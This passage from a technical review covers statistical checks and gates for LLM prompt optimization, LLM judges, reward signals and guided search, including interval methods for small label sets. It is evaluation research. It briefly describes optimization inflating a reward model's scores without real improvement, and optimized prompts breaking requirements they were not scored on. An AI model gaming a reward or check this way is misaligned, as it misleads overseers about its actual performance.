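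More validation items made GEPA's reported gains much more accurate without improving its prompts. Every run of the first two GEPA conditions had the same budget of 2,250 scored answers, so a smaller validation set left more of the budget for search. GEPA found 91 candidates on average with 16 items but only 9 with 256. The extra search with the smaller set seems to have made up for the noisier choice of prompt. MIPROv2 compared nearly the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. These results don't cast doubt on the gains in the GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

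*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with an LLM judge that looks for missing facts in AI-written clinical notes. The team used GEPA to improve the prompt that checks each fact, with 45 consultations to learn from and another 20 to decide which prompts to keep. They measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below a correct version of the same note, counting ties as half.

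The winning prompt was 5.2 points better than the original on the 20 consultations but 2.3 points worse on 47 held-out ones (95% interval from 7.4 points worse to 2.7 points better). A paired test on the 20 consultations would already have raised doubts, since the new prompt won 8 comparisons and lost 3, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23). GEPA also rewrote a different judge's prompt, and that version passed a decision rule fixed in advance but was only 0.4 points better on the held-out consultations.

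A held-out result applies only to the settings used in the test. An earlier GEPA run by Fox and colleagues produced a prompt with instructions for the judge to list the facts in the consultation and check them one by one, but the judge had no reasoning budget to do this. With a larger budget, the same prompt's score for missing facts on the held-out consultations rose from 0.546 to 0.669, where 0.5 is chance.

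A small selection set can also hide a real difference. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimized the prompts of three AI agents that decide together whether evidence supports a claim. Two versions of the prompts tied on the development set, each getting 16 of 24 examples right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out examples, one version scored 59.2%, better than the original's 53.3%, while the other scored 50.8%, worse than the original.

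Ji compared seven new versions on the held-out examples, so picking the best one reintroduced the winner's curse. The best version beat the original with a p-value of 0.016, but correcting for seven comparisons raised this to about 0.11. Its lead was 5.8 points on the held-out examples and 5.0 points on a second set of 120 examples, so some of the improvement is probably real.

### Estimating the gain after the search

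A developer can leave the loop unchanged and measure its total gain on separate items at the end. Hu and Tang did this by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items not used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop needs to score four proposals per round on 16 items each.

They compared three ways of estimating the gain over 151 runs with 16 selection items, treating the gain on other held-out items as the true gain. The true gain averaged 6.2 points.

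| Estimate | Average error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report, corrected with the selection model | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation. The 64-item audit removed the bias, but its typical error was still almost as large as the average gain. Detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

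An audit is less useful when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit. The audit also works only once, because if the developer changes the loop after a disappointing result and audits it again on the same 64 items, those items become part of the selection.

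*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a reporting method that also begins after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of labelled items that the search never used. SIREN splits this pool many times, each time using one part to give every candidate a weight that grows with its score and the other part to measure how well the weighted mixture performs. It averages the results over all splits to get the final estimate, then calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items, without repeating the search.

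Zhang and colleagues prove that these intervals have the right coverage for a fixed shortlist and a large pool, even though the same items are used for both selection and evaluation. The proof requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover a rule that always takes the top candidate.

The weights also affect what the estimate means. In the main experiments, candidates with accuracies of 80% and 60% would get weights of about 55% and 45%. SIREN would then estimate 71%, the expected accuracy of choosing between the two at random with those probabilities. A developer who deploys the better candidate would get 80%. Giving that candidate more weight would narrow the gap. SIREN's guarantee no longer applies if the developer uses its results to continue the search, because the shortlist then depends on the pool.

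### Limiting what a held-out set reveals

A developer who checks candidates against held-out items throughout the search can limit what each check reveals, an approach studied in adaptive data analysis. Suppose each check returns only "accept" or "reject", and the developer submits 20 candidates in sequence. Each candidate may depend on all the earlier results, so the loop could arrive at any of about a million candidates. To be safe, the held-out scores must be close to the true scores for all of them.

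Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a limit for any number $M$ of possible candidates. With $n$ random items, there is at least a 95% chance that none of their accuracies is overstated by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| How the developer submits candidates | $M$ | Limit with 100 items (points) | Limit with 1,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 1 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
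| 20, all chosen in advance | 20 | 17.3 | 5.5 |
| Up to 20 in turn, stopping after the second acceptance | 210 | 20.4 | 6.5 |
| 20 in turn, with no limit on acceptances | 1,048,575 | 29.0 | 9.2 |

Stopping early helps because it leaves fewer possible sequences of answers. The limits hold even for a search that tries to exploit the answers, so ordinary loops usually do better than the limits. The limits no longer apply if the developer also sees exact scores or reads the mistakes on held-out items, since either reveals more than a yes or no.

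Hu and Tang cite two methods of this kind, both from 2015. The Ladder, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's score on the search data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the search score. Otherwise, the developer sees the held-out score with random noise added. Both methods keep the reported scores accurate over many more submissions than unrestricted reuse would allow. Their guarantees are mainly useful with thousands of items, because with a hundred, the guaranteed error margins are wider than most gains developers are looking for.

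*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that checks every change on held-out items, but its threshold for passing is too low. The loop repairs an AI agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A repair has to help on 50 questions and then pass a check on 100 held-out ones. By default, it passes the held-out check if accuracy doesn't fall. A repair with no real effect would therefore pass it at least half the time, and Nakajima estimates that accuracy varies by 2 to 4 points between runs.

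In five experiments, 16 repairs reached the held-out check and 14 passed. In four of them, held-out accuracy ended 5 to 10 points higher. In the fifth, the loop accepted six repairs, five of them changes to the agent's prompt. The recorded held-out gain peaked at 9 points after the third prompt change, but the loop accepted two more changes and finished with a gain of 1 point. At the end, the agent got 7 questions right that it had originally got wrong, and 6 wrong that it had originally got right.

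Nakajima recommends a higher threshold and a rule that stops the loop when gains level off. Even with both changes, the final score on the 100 questions would still be biased, because the loop reuses those questions for every repair that reaches the check. For an unbiased estimate, Nakajima proposes testing the finished agent on a third set of questions that the loop has never used.

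## Turning checks into a decision to optimize, hold back or collect labels

A gate needs a statistic, a threshold, a fallback, and estimates of the harm from passing an unreliable signal and from rejecting a reliable one. The statistic might be Youden's J, the gain on held-out items, or the lower end of an interval for either. If it falls below the threshold, the developer uses the fallback, such as keeping the current system. The two harm estimates determine how strict the threshold should be.

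### What each error costs

Let $G$ be the gain from optimizing a good signal, $L$ the loss from optimizing a poor one, and $p$ the probability that the signal is good. Compared with leaving the system alone, optimizing has an expected value of

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $L/(G+L)$. If the gain and the loss are equal, the developer needs to be more than 50% sure of the signal. The threshold rises to 86% if the loss is six times the gain, and to 98% if it is fifty times the gain. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a language model guided an automated search, the loss was typically about six times the gain and at worst about fifty times.

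A gate changes the calculation because it stops some of the poor signals and some of the good ones. If it has a false-pass rate $a$ and a false-rejection rate $b$, its expected value is

$$p(1-b)G - (1-p)aL$$

In the table below, 80% of signals are good, and optimizing a good signal gains 1 point. The lenient gate passes 30% of poor signals and rejects 10% of good ones. The strict gate passes 5% of poor signals and rejects 30% of good ones.

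| Rule | Loss of 1 point | Loss of 6 points | Loss of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always optimize | +0.60 | −0.40 | −9.20 |
| Lenient gate | +0.66 | +0.36 | −2.28 |
| Strict gate | +0.55 | +0.50 | +0.06 |
| Never optimize | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict gate does worse than no gate when the loss is small, because it rejects too many good signals. But when the loss is 50 points, the strict gate is the only rule that beats never optimizing, and only slightly.

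The same arithmetic limits the value of more labels. With a loss of 6 points, an error-free gate would have an expected value of 0.80 points. Extra labels can therefore add at most 0.30 points to the strict gate's expected value, and they are worth collecting only if the improvement exceeds their cost.

### Requiring enough data and a narrow interval

A simple safeguard is to act on a statistic only when it is precise. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SFGA*, apply this to buying training data. Their gate looks at three qualities of a dataset: its diversity, the share of usable examples (utility) and the share of near-duplicates (redundancy). Cheap measurements give an estimate and a 95% interval for each. The gate decides from these measurements alone if all of the following hold:

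- At least two of the three qualities have 20 or more observations and an interval no wider than 0.25.
- No quality is borderline, meaning that its interval contains the threshold or its estimate lies within 0.05 of it. The thresholds are at least 0.15 for diversity, at least 0.55 for utility and at most 0.25 for redundancy.
- The precisely measured qualities all pass or all fail.

Otherwise the case goes to a debate, in which one language model argues for buying, another argues against, and a third decides.

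The limit on interval width is usually harder to meet than the minimum of 20 observations. For a rate between 50% and 75%, meeting it takes roughly 45 to 60 observations. The judge in the 40-label example would meet both conditions for its true-positive rate, which has an interval about 0.21 wide, but neither for its false-positive rate, which is based on 8 bad answers and has an interval about 0.52 wide.

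Tian and colleagues tested the gate on 12 artificial datasets, five times each. The accuracy and F1 scores they report imply these error counts (F1 combines precision with the share of good datasets that a rule buys):

| Rule | Bad datasets bought | Good datasets rejected | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements alone | 15 | 0 | $0.004 |
| Debate every time | 1 | 9 | $0.020 |
| Gate | 1 | 5 | $0.017 |

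The gate made 54 of 60 decisions correctly, compared with 45 for the measurements alone. It avoided 14 bad purchases but missed 5 good ones, so it is the better rule unless missing a good dataset is more than 2.8 times as bad as buying a bad one.

The gate sent 50 of the 60 cases to debate, so its results depend heavily on a fallback with serious faults. The side arguing against buying won 80% of debates, and swapping the order of the two advocates changed 52% of the verdicts. Tian and colleagues also defined a good dataset by the same three qualities and thresholds that the gate uses. The test therefore shows that the gate can recover those definitions from noisy measurements, but not whether an approved dataset would train a better model.

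### Declaring the gate before seeing the data

A developer who sets a threshold after seeing the results can always find one that the preferred signal passes. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, avoided this by setting their threshold in advance. They studied search systems that rank products using sellers' descriptions. Their method lowers a product's score for each relevant claim that a supplied file of evidence doesn't support. It relies on a language model to sort the claims into five categories, such as "supported" and "unsupported".

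They required a macro-F1 of at least 0.75 and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.60 before using a model's labels in their main analysis. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category. They measured both on 370 claims from 10 searches that were not used for tuning. Two people had labelled these claims, with a kappa of 0.83 before they settled their disagreements, so people could meet the kappa requirement.

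All three models failed. The best local model had a macro-F1 of 0.374 and a kappa of 0.442. Xia and colleagues kept the gate as declared and reported the models' effects on the rankings only as diagnostics.

With the labels the researchers assigned when writing the claims, the penalty cut the share of products with fabricated details that reached the top three from 65% to 43%. With the best model's labels, it achieved 79% of that reduction and pushed no honest descriptions out of the top three.

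Much of this contrast comes from the gate's statistics. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, including one with only 13 of the 370 claims. Both statistics also count confusions among the other categories, although only the label "unsupported" lowers a score. The model caught 82% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others, which gives a J of about 0.78.

This looks like a false rejection, but the evidence isn't conclusive. When Xia and colleagues used the human labels for the penalty instead, the share of plain, honest descriptions in the top three fell by 30 percentage points on the 10 searches. The whole drop came from five basic claims that the annotators considered unsupported and the researchers did not. Until someone settles which labels are right, we also can't be sure that the model harmed no honest descriptions.

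Relaxing the gate after seeing these results would have defeated its purpose. A developer who prefers J for the penalty decision can declare it the new statistic, but has to test it on new labels.

### Returning no new policy

Reinforcement learning has a well-developed gate of this kind. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, describes an algorithm that starts with records of an existing policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The developer sets a minimum acceptable performance and a tolerated risk of falling below it, such as 5%. The algorithm uses one part of the records to find a promising new policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance. If the bound meets the minimum, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old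 policy stays in use.

The new policy has never run, so the algorithm has to estimate its performance from the old policy's records. It gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have made more likely:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward in episode $i$, and each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to take action $a_{it}$ in situation $s_{it}$. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the fractions multiply to give that episode a weight of 59,049, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. The bound is then very low, so the algorithm returns no solution even if the new policy is better. The problem would be worse for a language model, whose responses can contain hundreds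 of tokens.

The strictest version of the bound holds for any distribution of bounded rewards but needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tried bounds from a t-test and from the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. These bounds need fewer episodes but are only approximately valid.

The same logic applies to an ordinary labelled test. Suppose the current system is right 80% of the time and a new one scores 84% on 100 fresh items. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the new system's accuracy is about 78%, which is below 80%, so the gate keeps the current system. The same score on 400 items gives a bound of 81%, and the new system passes.

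Later work made the fallback more selective and allowed more kinds of requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), by Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes, applies the fallback to individual actions. The new policy keeps the old policy's probability for an action in any situation where the records contain too few examples of that action, and changes only the other probabilities. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), by Thomas and colleagues, lets users specify other requirements, such as fairness between groups, and its method also returns no solution when the data can't support them.

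The guarantees in all this work apply only to the recorded rewards. If those rewards come from a reward model that overrates long answers, the algorithm can report an improvement with high confidence when only the reward model's scores have improved.

### When guidance is worse than none

Du and colleagues compared a search guided by a language model with the same search without it. Both searched 96 machine-learning pipelines for a good one, where each pipeline combined a type of model, a way of preparing the data and a group of settings. In each of eight rounds, the language model received the validation scores so far and chose the next pipeline to try. The search kept the pipeline with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data at the end. The control search picked eight pipelines at random.

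The measure was AUC, the chance that a pipeline scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guidance from Llama-3.1-8B gave worse results than random search on 7 of 8 datasets. The loss was typically about 0.03, but on Adult, a dataset about incomes, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even an ideal guide gained at most about 0.005, because random search already came close to the best option. Better models mostly removed the large losses:

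| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| Bank marketing | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-g | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than random search on five of the six datasets, so size alone didn't make a model safe. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Du and colleagues chose the six datasets partly because the small Llama had done badly on them.

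When a response didn't name a valid pipeline, the search picked one at random. This happened most often on Credit-g, in 18 of 64 rounds, and Credit-g was the only dataset where the small Llama did no harm. It never happened on Adult. The damage therefore came from valid but poor suggestions.

The largest losses should be read with some caution. The small Llama's output was deterministic in these runs, so eight repetitions on one dataset may contain little more information than a single run. The loss on Adult disappeared with 250 pipelines and 20 rounds instead of 96 and 8. The same model did no clear harm in other tasks and helped slightly with choosing settings for document retrieval. But the problem also occurred in CAAFE, a published system in which a language model proposes new data features. CAAFE lost up to 0.090 with the same Llama model.

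### Random and directional mistakes

To find out which mistakes matter, Du and colleagues started with a good search rule and replaced some or all of its choices. Replacing every choice with a random one worsened the result by at most 0.005, since that turns the search into random search. Replacing every choice with the worst remaining pipeline worsened it by 0.019 to 0.093, but on most datasets the loss passed 0.01 only when 60% to 90% of the choices were replaced this way. Because the search keeps its best result, one to three good rounds out of eight were usually enough.

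Their model of the search treats a bad suggestion as a wasted round and a good one as worth $m$ random picks. If a share $q$ of suggestions are good and a share $\beta$ are bad, $T$ rounds are worth on average

$$T\,\big(1 + q(m-1) - \beta\big)$$

random picks. Guidance can therefore help only if $q(m-1) > \beta$. With $q = 0.3$, $m = 3$ and $\beta = 0.3$, eight guided rounds are worth 10.4 random picks.

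Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. If half of all pipelines are good, a random round finds a good one 50% of the time. In a guided round, a good suggestion succeeds with probability 7/8, an uninformed one with probability 1/2 and a bad one never, so with the same numbers the round succeeds 46.25% of the time. Extra picks add little when one pick is often enough, and a bad suggestion wastes a round that would otherwise have had a 50% chance. Nobody has measured $q$, $m$ and $\beta$ for a real model, so a developer can't use the condition to decide whether to proceed.

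Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, as in reinforcement learning, but here errors do harm by directing a limited number of trials to the wrong places.

### A gate inside the search

Du and colleagues then added a gate that compares each new pipeline's validation score with the best so far during the search. If the score is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, the language model guides the next round. Otherwise, the next pick is random. The gate uses only results the search has already produced, but it can detect bad advice only after a round has been used to test it.

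Validation scores are noisy, so an adaptive version first estimates how far the ranking of pipelines can be trusted. It draws many new validation sets by resampling the original examples with replacement, then recalculates every tried pipeline's score and ranks the pipelines again. The bootstrap ranking stability $\hat\rho$ measures how well these rankings agree. The tolerance is

$$\tau = \tau_{\min} + (1-\hat\rho)(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

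With limits of 0.01 and 0.05, the tolerance is 0.014 at a stability of 0.9 and 0.03 at a stability of 0.5. The gate is more lenient when the ranking is less stable; the rationale is that an unreliable score is a poor basis for overruling the language model.

The comparison of loss and gain above, however, makes doubt about the evidence a reason to use the fallback when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Du and colleagues' method can also abstain when stability is low, ignoring the language model and choosing at random for the remaining rounds. The right response also depends on why the ranking is unstable. If the tried pipelines are almost equally good, their order will change between resamples, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

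They tested the gates in complete searches. The first two rows of the table come from a test on eight datasets and the other three from a test on six.

| Method | Average AUC compared with random search |
|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance | −0.00032 (95% interval −0.00140 to +0.00072) |
| Adaptive tolerance | −0.00038 (−0.00166 to +0.00078) |
| No gate | −0.00541 |
| Random pick after any trial that doesn't improve the best score | +0.00046 |
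| Learned detector of harmful suggestions | −0.00015 |

The adaptive gate did not beat the fixed one (difference −0.00006, interval −0.00109 to +0.00090). Both gates kept the average loss below 0.002, the margin Du and colleagues used, but this doesn't show they are safe on every dataset. Random search did equally well without calling a language model, so for these tasks the simplest decision is to leave the model out.

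A check can do well on its own test but add little in use, as the learned detector did. It classifies a suggestion as harmful from its validation score, how far that score is from the best one, and the stage of the search. It had an AUC of 0.982 on suggestions from real searches on held-out datasets. But the complete search with the detector ended slightly below random search on average, and the simple rule did at least as well.

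The definition of harm probably made the detector look better than it was. A suggestion counted as harmful if it failed to improve the best score and left at least 0.01 of possible improvement unused. One of the detector's three inputs is the difference from the best score, which directly shows whether the first condition is met. With the same three inputs, the detector reached only 0.76 on planted faults. It also identifies a bad suggestion only after the search has tried it.

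The fallback used when a gate rejects a suggestion can also distort a test of the gate. In an earlier set of runs, a learned filter ended with a higher score than random search on three of four datasets, but it replaced each rejected suggestion with the untried pipeline that had the best validation score. A real search doesn't have validation scores for pipelines it hasn't tried.

Du and colleagues also tried to approve or reject a language model as a search guide by running a few trial rounds before the main search and counting the suggestions that scored below the best so far. The count didn't separate good guides from bad ones, because a good guide finds a strong pipeline early and nearly everything it suggests afterward scores lower, including sensible exploration. They recommend comparing the guided search with an unguided one over the number of rounds the developer plans to use.

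### A gate that rejected every candidate

A strict gate can also block large improvements. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran three prompt optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, on several tasks. One was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The initial prompt required the response to be a single JSON object with valid citations and an answer of at most 20 words. It also required the model to decline questions that the text couldn't answer. The optimizers received only the accuracy of the answers.

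The gate, which Han and Kim fixed in advance, compared the three best prompts from each run with the initial prompt on validation items. A prompt passed only if it caused no net increase in violations of any requirement. If none passed, the gate returned the initial prompt, as it did in all nine HotpotQA runs. Accuracy with the gate was 18.7%, while the rejected prompts averaged between 41% and 54%.

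The rejected prompts had a real fault, but a narrow one. They led the model to reason before giving its answer, and responses had a limit of 200 tokens. Many responses ended before the answer appeared, and Han and Kim's rules counted a missing answer as a violation of every requirement on content. After seeing the results, they tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Prompt from | Accuracy, 200 tokens | No readable answer, 200 tokens | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens |
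|---|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt | 19.3% | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 27.5% | 62.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 13.9% | 54.9% |

With the higher limit, every response contained a readable answer, and violations of the rules on citations, declining and length rose by at most half a percentage point. Some responses still put reasoning before the JSON object, which matters if the software that reads them can't skip it. Whether the gate was wrong to reject the prompts depends on whether the developer can raise the limit when using the system. If the limit must stay at 200 tokens, up to 47% of responses would be useless. If it can be raised, the gate discarded prompts that were about three times as accurate because of a setting that takes seconds to change.

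The threshold of zero, which allowed no increase in violations, was also too strict. In three HotpotQA runs, the initial prompt became a candidate and failed by one or two items when compared with its own earlier results. If an unchanged prompt has a 30% probability of failing each of four independent requirements by chance, it passes all four only 24% of the time. Allowing a small increase in violations, chosen according to how serious a violation is, would avoid most of these rejections.

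Han and Kim also built the requirements into the score used during optimization, so any violation reduced an item's score to zero. GEPA's prompts then produced strictly valid JSON 74% of the time instead of 19%, but accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. TextGrad's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its runs on HotpotQA and a second question-answering task. Neither type of gate met their goal of halving new violations while losing at most one point of accuracy.

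### Warning signs after approval

Optimization changes a system's outputs, so a signal that passed the initial checks can become unreliable later. Developers can watch for this with measures that need no trusted labels, such as growing disagreement among reward models or a sudden increase in responses formatted as lists.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, train models with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for each question. A judge marks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In the first round of their self-training method, the model to be trained searches for information and writes the rubrics. After each round, the newly trained model writes the rubrics for the next one, so a fault in the model can make its own reward worse.

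Their warning sign is reward polarization, the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99. GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the responses to it get the same extreme reward. If $P_n$ is the polarization in round $n$, the rule is to stop when

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\; 2P_{n-1})$$

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, polarization was 0.096 in the first round, 0.054 in the second and 0.195 in the third, which exceeded the limit of 0.15. Mei and colleagues continued training anyway as a test. The average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down completely in the fifth. They report the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model.

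The warning came one round early, which would have been enough to keep an earlier version of the model. The evidence is thin, though, because Mei and colleagues don't test the rule on any runs beyond those they use to illustrate it. Polarization could also rise because the model really did learn to meet every criterion. A warning is therefore a reason to label some current outputs before deciding whether to stop.

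### Spending trusted checks during a run

A developer with a limited number of trusted checks has to decide which outputs to check. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies this choice for a system that tries different prompts or configurations on incoming requests. In each round, the system picks a configuration, receives an easily obtained diagnostic such as the type of request, and then decides whether to use a trusted check on the result. Only some request types reveal which configuration is better, and the system isn't told which ones.

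Wu's basic algorithm spreads the checks so that every plausible group of informative types gets a share. If any one of five types could be the only informative one, each type gets a fifth of the checks. If one type is in every plausible group, all the checks can go to that type. Once the budget is spent, the algorithm picks the configuration that best explains the results. If the run ends before the algorithm has made enough checks, it returns "insufficient audits" instead of a recommendation.

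The accompanying guarantee requires many checks. Suppose two configurations are compared on five types of request. On one type, the better configuration is right 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. On the other four types, both are right half the time. Wu's bound on the chance of choosing the wrong configuration falls below 5% only after about 850 trusted checks. The bound is very cautious, since about 20 checks on just the type where the configurations differ would usually reveal such a large difference.

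Wu also describes an adaptive version that shifts checks to wherever they would best distinguish between the remaining possible explanations, while reserving a set share for the original fixed plan. In simulations, it chose better configurations on average than the fixed plan, provided its starting list of explanations was exactly right. The theory assumes such a list, and Wu's replays of real AI tasks don't test a complete system that has to learn the list from data.

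## How checks fail when labels are few

Suppose a gate passes any signal that agrees with at least 80% of the trusted labels. A signal that is right 70% of the time should fail, and one that is right 85% of the time should pass. But the result depends on which outputs the developer happened to label, so either signal can end up on the wrong side of the threshold. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each error:

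| Trusted labels | 70%-accurate signal passes | 85%-accurate signal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 17% |
| 40 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the gate requires 90% agreement on 20 labels, the weaker signal passes only 4% of the time, but the better one fails 60% of the time. Reducing both errors to about 5% takes more labels, roughly 80, and a threshold near 79%.

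The judge in the 40-label example agreed with 35 of the 40 labels, or 87.5%. A 95% interval for its true agreement runs from 74% to 95%. A judge that accepts every answer would agree with 80% of the labels. The example judge matched the label on six answers that the always-accept judge got wrong, and missed it on three that the always-accept judge got right. That split could easily arise by chance, so 40 labels are too few to establish that the example judge agrees with people more often than the always-accept judge does.

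### Intervals that are too narrow

The example judge accepted 2 of the 8 bad answers, for a false-positive rate of 25%. The textbook 95% interval for a rate relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of items. For 2 out of 8, the interval runs from −5% to 55%, although a rate can't be negative. If the judge had accepted none of the 8, the interval would run from 0 to 0, as if there were no uncertainty. A judge that really accepts 5% of bad answers would produce that result 66% of the time.

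Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests per accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the procedure five times. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 87% for 30 questions, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3. Bootstrap intervals also missed the true value too often.

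The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, corrects most of this. It contains every rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 2 out of 8, this gives 7% to 59%. For 0 out of 8, it gives 0% to 32%.

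The Beta-Bernoulli method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible rates before any data arrive. If every rate is equally likely at the start and the judge accepts $k$ of $n$ bad answers, the updated distribution is

$$\theta \mid k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 7% to 60% for 2 out of 8 and from 0.3% to 34% for 0 out of 8.

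Both methods came close to the stated coverage at every sample size that Bowyer and colleagues simulated. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary. The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones.

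Correct intervals can be too wide to settle a decision. A method by Robert Newcombe combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference between two rates. The example judge has a Youden's J of 0.66, and this method gives an interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.85. The judge almost certainly does better than chance, but if its errors are purely random, training might keep from 28% to 85% of the reward gap a perfect judge would provide. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 8 bad answers. Getting an interval for the false-positive rate that is about 20 percentage points wide would take around 70. If one answer in five is bad, the developer would have to label about 350 random answers to find that many.

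### Labels that share a source

All these formulas assume that the labels are independent. Labels for several answers to the same question, or for several versions of one problem, contain less information than the same number of unrelated labels. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems in the ten-template samples as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

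Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If $n$ labels come in groups of $m$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent labels, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for these problems, so the 100 variants were worth about 13 independent problems. A developer who labels five answers to each of eight questions has 40 labels, but if $\rho$ is 0.5, they are also worth only about 13.

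The usual remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the interval, but this needs many groups. With ten templates, the interval's coverage was 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one. Qiu did better by estimating $\rho$ from separate results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% when the problems came from few sources, but coverage was as low as 76% when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

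### Faults that a small sample misses

A developer can also mistake a non-significant result for evidence that nothing got worse. Suppose a gate approves a new version of a system unless a significance test shows that it is worse. Of all items, the new version gets 15% wrong that the old one got right, and 5% right that the old one got wrong, so its accuracy is 10 points lower. With 40 items, McNemar's test at the 5% level detects this drop only about 26% of the time, so the gate would approve the worse version about three times out of four.

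To avoid this, the developer can require evidence that any loss is smaller than a chosen margin, as Zhang did with a margin of 1.5 points in the study of leaky test suites. This takes many labels. If the two versions differ on 20% of items but have exactly the same overall score, ruling out a loss of 5 points takes about 216 items.

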